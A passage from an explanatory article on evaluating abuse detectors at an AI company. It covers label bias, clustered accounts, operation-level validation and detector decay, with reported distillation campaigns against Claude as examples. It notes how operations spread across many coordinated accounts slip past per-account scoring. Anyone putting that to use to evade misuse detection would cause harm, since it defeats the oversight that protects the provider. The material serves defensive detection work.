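Bans make the next round's results even more misleading. After the company bans the 500, 25 members of the first group and 475 of the second remain. If nobody returns and the next version catches the same share of each group, it finds about 24 people in each, or 48 in total. The company could report that abuse had fallen by 90%, although half of the bad actors remain and the detector's recall among them is only 9.5%.

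*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains why standard monitoring can overlook this. Programs that watch for changes in a model's error rate calculate it only from verified cases. The estimate is out of date if labels merely arrive late, but if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, it is biased, and waiting longer doesn't fix it.

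Banks have tried to keep labels from different sources separate. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines one classifier trained on investigators' feedback about recent alerts with another trained on labels that arrive later. A weight controls how much each contributes to the final score. An AI company could similarly train one model on cases from its own flags and another on outside referrals, so that hundreds of flagged cases would not outweigh a few dozen referrals.

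The company can also reserve a fixed share of its reviews, such as 200 out of 2,000, for accounts that the detector scored low. Like the random investigations described earlier, these reviews find far more offenders when they sample from a suspicious group than from the whole platform. If the 475 missed offenders were among 25,000 low-scoring accounts of one kind, 200 random reviews of those accounts would find about four.

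Four cases are few, but the company knows the labeling probability e(x), which is usually hard to estimate, because it chose to review one account in 125. Each case therefore represents about 125 bad actors, which suggests 500 in the group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 200 to 1,260. Weighting each case by 125 in training would be risky, because the model could learn the quirks of four people. The cases are more useful as a warning that the detector is missing a group and as a starting point for further investigation.

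### Thousands of accounts, a handful of operations

The clearest published examples of operations with many accounts are distillation campaigns. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to copy Claude this way. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Later that year, Anthropic described further campaigns, including these four.

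| Company behind the campaign | Period in 2026 | Accounts reported | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 273 during ten of the days | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

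If Anthropic labeled every account in the table as a confirmed case, it would have about 12,000 cases from only four operations. Alibaba and Moonshot would supply 85% of them, so a detector trained on them would mostly learn how those two companies operate.

Account counts also depend on the period and on what investigators include. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic, in a June letter, counted almost 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign between April 22 and June 5. The campaign is one operation whichever figure a company uses.

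A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information such a list contains:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of accounts and *m* is the number per operation. The correlation ρ measures how similar the detector's results are for accounts in the same operation, so it is 1 if the detector always catches or misses an operation's accounts together. Suppose the hypothetical company's 100 confirmed accounts belong to five operations with 20 accounts each. The company then has five effective cases if ρ is 1, and still fewer than ten if ρ is 0.5.

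The recall estimate is less precise when test accounts belong to the same operations. With 40 of 50 unrelated test accounts flagged, the interval was 67% to 89%. If the 50 accounts instead belong to five operations and the detector flags every account in four of them, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval is 38% to 96%.

An operation's accounts have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. With five operations, the company can train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each has been the test case once. The average result shows how well the detector finds an operation that is new to it. If there are enough operations, the company should also train on older ones and test on newer ones, because the detector will face future offenders.

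Deciding which accounts form one operation can be difficult. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers served several companies. If Anthropic grouped accounts by the company behind each request, the same account could appear in both the training and test sets. The split should treat all strongly linked accounts as one group, even if several customers used them.

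Scoring accounts one at a time can miss an operation spread across many accounts. In Anthropic's example, a request for careful data analysis looked harmless on its own and became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic tries to trace reseller accounts to an organization and act against all of them, instead of banning them individually.

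The company should therefore report recall for operations as well as for accounts. If the detector flags 50 of an operation's 1,000 accounts, its account recall for that operation is 5%, but investigators who follow links between accounts may find the other 950. If all 1,000 accounts look equally harmless, the detector may flag none, and investigators would have no account to start from.

### Signs of decay

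A stable number of flags is poor evidence that a detector still works, because most flags fall on innocent accounts. If offenders change their behavior and the recall of the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of flags drops only from 10,799 to 10,399, but precision falls from 7.4% to 3.8%. Precision would fall by the same amount if the number of offenders halved or the false positive rate doubled.

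| What changed | Flags | Confirmed precision | Recall on cases from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,799 | 7.4% | 80% |
| Offenders changed their behavior | 10,399 | 3.8% | 40% |
| Half of the offenders left | 10,399 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Innocent users changed their behavior | 20,798 | 3.8% | 80% |

If the number of flags doubles, the company should look at what innocent users are doing differently and retrain on a fresh pool. If the number is steady while precision falls, either there are fewer bad actors or the detector is missing more of them. The company can't tell which from its own flags, so it needs newly found cases from outside sources, such as other companies or researchers. If the detector had already flagged 16 of 40 such offenders, the recall estimate would be 40%, with an interval of 26% to 55%. That is clearly below the interval of 65% to 90% that the company would have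 estimated from 32 of 40.

The company has to count only cases that outsiders found independently. If it sends its own indicators to a social media company and receives a list of matching accounts, the detector will do well on that list because it helped produce the list. The company also has to record whether the detector flagged each account before the tip arrived, since an investigator who has read the tip may rerun the detector on a longer history.

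Confirmed precision is a noisy signal too. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 7.4% to 3.8%, the company would have to review about 650 randomly chosen flags before the change and 650 after it. At 200 reviews a month, each set would take more than three months. Checking the highest-scoring accounts would be quicker, but offenders who have changed their behavior may no longer be among them.

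Large operations can also make the detector seem to improve and then decay. If one operation opened 5,000 accounts on the hypothetical platform and the detector caught 80% of them, precision would rise from 7.4% to 32%. Once the company banned the operation, precision would fall back to 7.4%, even though the detector had not changed. Counting each operation once would show that a single offender had appeared and been banned.
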